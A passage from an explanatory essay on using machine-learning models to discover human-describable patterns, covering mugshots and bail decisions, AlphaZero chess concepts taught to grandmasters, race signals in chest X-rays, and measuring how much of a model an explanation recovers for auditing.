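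Both companies also have a commercial interest in the result, since one develops the tools credited with the discovery and the other developed the model. That is a good reason to want confirmation from independent researchers. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way. It describes its contribution as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, and the evidence supports that claim better than it supports a blood test based on the result. But a simpler method might have been enough, as it was when Kantamneni and colleagues used an ordinary probe to trace a punctuation shortcut.

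### What judges see in a face

Ludwig and Mullainathan did more to check that the description matched what the model had learned. They studied hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. They trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mugshot alone.

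The network's AUROC was only 0.625, but judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information. The face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that the researchers could predict. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest predictions, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences.

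To test whether the network's predictions merely reflected familiar factors, Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for age, sex, race, skin colour and traits that psychologists have studied in faces, such as how trustworthy or dominant a person looks. Together these explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and controlling for them hardly reduced its ability to predict judges' decisions. The network also remained highly predictive after the researchers controlled for people's guesses about whom the judge would detain.

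To find the rest of the pattern, the researchers used a generative model to alter mugshots so that the predicted chance of detention rose or fell while the face otherwise changed as little as possible. Comparing two real faces would reveal little, because they differ in too many ways. The researchers might have seen whatever they expected in the altered faces, so they recruited participants online to interpret them. They showed the participants pairs of altered faces and rewarded them for guessing which face had the higher predicted chance of detention. The participants' accuracy started slightly above 50% and reached nearly 70% with feedback. They then described the differences in their own words.

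Many participants independently said that one face looked better groomed. A separate group rated mugshots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then made new pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. This time participants noticed that one face was wider or puffier, a feature the researchers called "heavy-faced".

Both features also predicted what judges did. Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and those with the heaviest faces 7 points less often than those with the least heavy. Both patterns held when the researchers controlled for demographics and the facial traits known from psychology. According to Dell and Rambachan, both hypotheses also held up on data not used to produce them. The hypotheses were new to people working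 in a public defender's office and a legal aid society.

These are correlations, so judges may be responding to something that tends to accompany grooming. Ludwig and Mullainathan found no sign that the features were merely proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which members of the public acted as judges, using criminal records and mugshots altered at random. Participants were more likely to detain people who looked less well groomed or less heavy-faced. Random assignment makes this good evidence that appearance affected the participants. But real judges see far more than a photograph and a record, and the researchers leave open whether appearance affects decisions in court.

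The study explains what judges respond to but doesn't justify those responses. The network predicts the judge's decision, not whether a defendant will flee or offend. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively attribute the face's influence to mistakes by judges. If a county trained a risk tool on mugshots and past detention decisions, the tool could repeat those mistakes, and a test against the judges' decisions would count them as correct. An auditor who knew that judges respond to grooming could check for this by altering the grooming in a set of photographs and comparing the tool's scores.

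Dell and Rambachan describe similar work on other kinds of data. Obermeyer and colleagues altered electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and found a new feature of the trace that predicts sudden cardiac death. Baron and colleagues used the case notes of child-protection investigators to generate hypotheses about what separates the best investigators from the rest. All of this work depends on people being able to put the pattern into words. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure cannot produce a concept that nobody yet understands.

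### Chess ideas taught by example

Chess shows how far people can get without a description of the pattern. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that don't appear in human games.

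Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its internal activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along weaker ones, and looked for a direction v that separated them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the internal activity after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a weaker one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. If v·z stays higher throughout the preferred continuation than throughout the weaker one, v may represent something the plan is meant to increase, such as control of space.

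Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the idea. They trained this version on example positions and tested it on new ones. A comparison version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Requiring an idea to be new to a fairly advanced version removed 97.6% of the candidates. A further check removed 27.1% of the rest because human games could explain them equally well, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

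Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to learn some of these ideas. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop to its best square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight from another square. This provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and the bishop then retreated to its best square. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

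The grandmasters matched AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's 2023 preprint, discusses an idea that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn and suggests that people give more weight to king safety than AlphaZero does.

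The improvement is promising but uncertain. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Given how much the results vary across the 13 ideas, it should be at least 0.3, though the gain would still be statistically significant. However, no grandmaster studied unrelated solutions for comparison, as one version of the program did. The researchers acknowledge that the players may simply have started looking for stranger moves, but think that players this experienced already do so.

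The researchers also admit that the chess ideas are hard to describe and that their descriptions may miss something. A lawyer could not challenge such an idea in court, and an auditor could not build a simple model from it. The grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero's choices in new positions.

In chess, that is worth learning because AlphaZero's moves are very strong. In medicine, the same result would be ambiguous. If an X-ray model relied on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, doctors who studied enough of its answers might learn to look at the tag. They would agree with the model more often, but their diagnoses would get worse at any hospital that used different tags.

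### Part of an explanation for X-rays

Researchers have also proposed ordinary explanations for the race signal in X-rays. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter reports that technical settings affect a network's race predictions, and that mitigating these effects reduces underdiagnosis bias, in which a diagnostic model misses disease more often in some groups than in others. Even a partial explanation is useful, because a hospital can record and standardise its settings without knowing what else contributes to the signal.

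The way an X-ray is taken could reveal a patient's race if staff image some groups differently. Suppose Black patients at one hospital more often have their X-rays taken in the emergency department, with a portable machine and from the front. A network could then predict race better than chance from the view alone, without using anatomy.

*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) tested another possible explanation, the histogram of grey values, on almost 300,000 X-rays from 2021. The two explanations may overlap, because exposure and image processing affect an image's brightness, but brightness also depends on the patient's body. An auditor could try to separate the two explanations by comparing patients imaged with identical settings, or by digitally changing an X-ray's brightness to see whether the predicted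 race changes.

Neither explanation seems complete. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could predict race well from images taken on a single machine, so differences between machines can't be the whole answer. Staff can still use one machine in different ways, so Lotter's explanation could account for some of what remains.

### How much of the model the pattern explains

Liang's measure of completeness offers a way to compare a named pattern with the original model. For AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, the share recovered is

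(simple model's AUROC − 0.5) / (original model's AUROC − 0.5).

The four cases use such different measures that only rough comparisons are possible.

| Case | Original model | Named pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | Accuracy similar to leading protein tests | AUROC of 0.78 from fragment length |
| Detention | 20.4-point gap between highest and lowest quarters | 5.5 points for grooming, 7 for heavy faces |
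| Race in X-rays | AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 at outside hospitals | Settings affect predictions, with no share established |
| Chess | AlphaZero's own moves | Grandmasters matched 25% before teaching, 47% after |

For Alzheimer's, 25 people are too few to calculate a useful share. If the original model had an AUROC of 0.85 on them, fragment length would recover 0.28/0.35, or 80%, of its advantage over guessing, but the ends of the interval for fragment length would give 17% and 129%. For detention, grooming produces about 27% of the network's gap and heavy faces about 34%. These figures can't be added together because some defendants have both features, but much of the gap could still come from other patterns. For X-rays, the best benchmark is Gichoya and colleagues' model based on age, sex, disease and build, which has an AUROC of 0.65 and recovers about a third of the networks' advantage over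 guessing.

The share can be low because the simple model uses the right information badly or because it lacks information that the original has. Liang separates these two causes for economic models. If an additive curve or a flexible black box does no better with the same 11 fragment measures, changing the formula won't help and researchers need to look for another pattern. If it does much better, they may already have the right measures and need a better description of how those measures combine.

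Equally accurate models can be right about different people, so an auditor should also compare the two models' predictions case by case. Ludwig and Mullainathan did something similar when they checked that ratings of grooming matched both the network's predictions and the judges' decisions.

The unexplained part matters because a model can combine a legitimate pattern with an unfair one. Suppose a bank shows that missed payments account for 80% of its credit model's advantage over guessing, and an auditor confirms that missed payments predict default in three other cities. These results support using missed payments, but the remaining 20% could still come from postcode. The auditor could check by building a simple model from missed payments alone and listing the applicants it accepts but the bank's model rejects. If 300 out of 400 such applicants live in the same few postcodes, the bank needs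 to explain why, even though missed payments predict default well.

The bank could follow Rudin's advice and use the simple model for its decisions, which would leave no unexplained part to audit. A bank that keeps the original model could hold the known pattern constant and look for the next one, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did after they found grooming. Each new pattern needs a test on data that no earlier round has used. Banks with millions of customers have enough data for many rounds, but a group of 25 patients is enough for only one.
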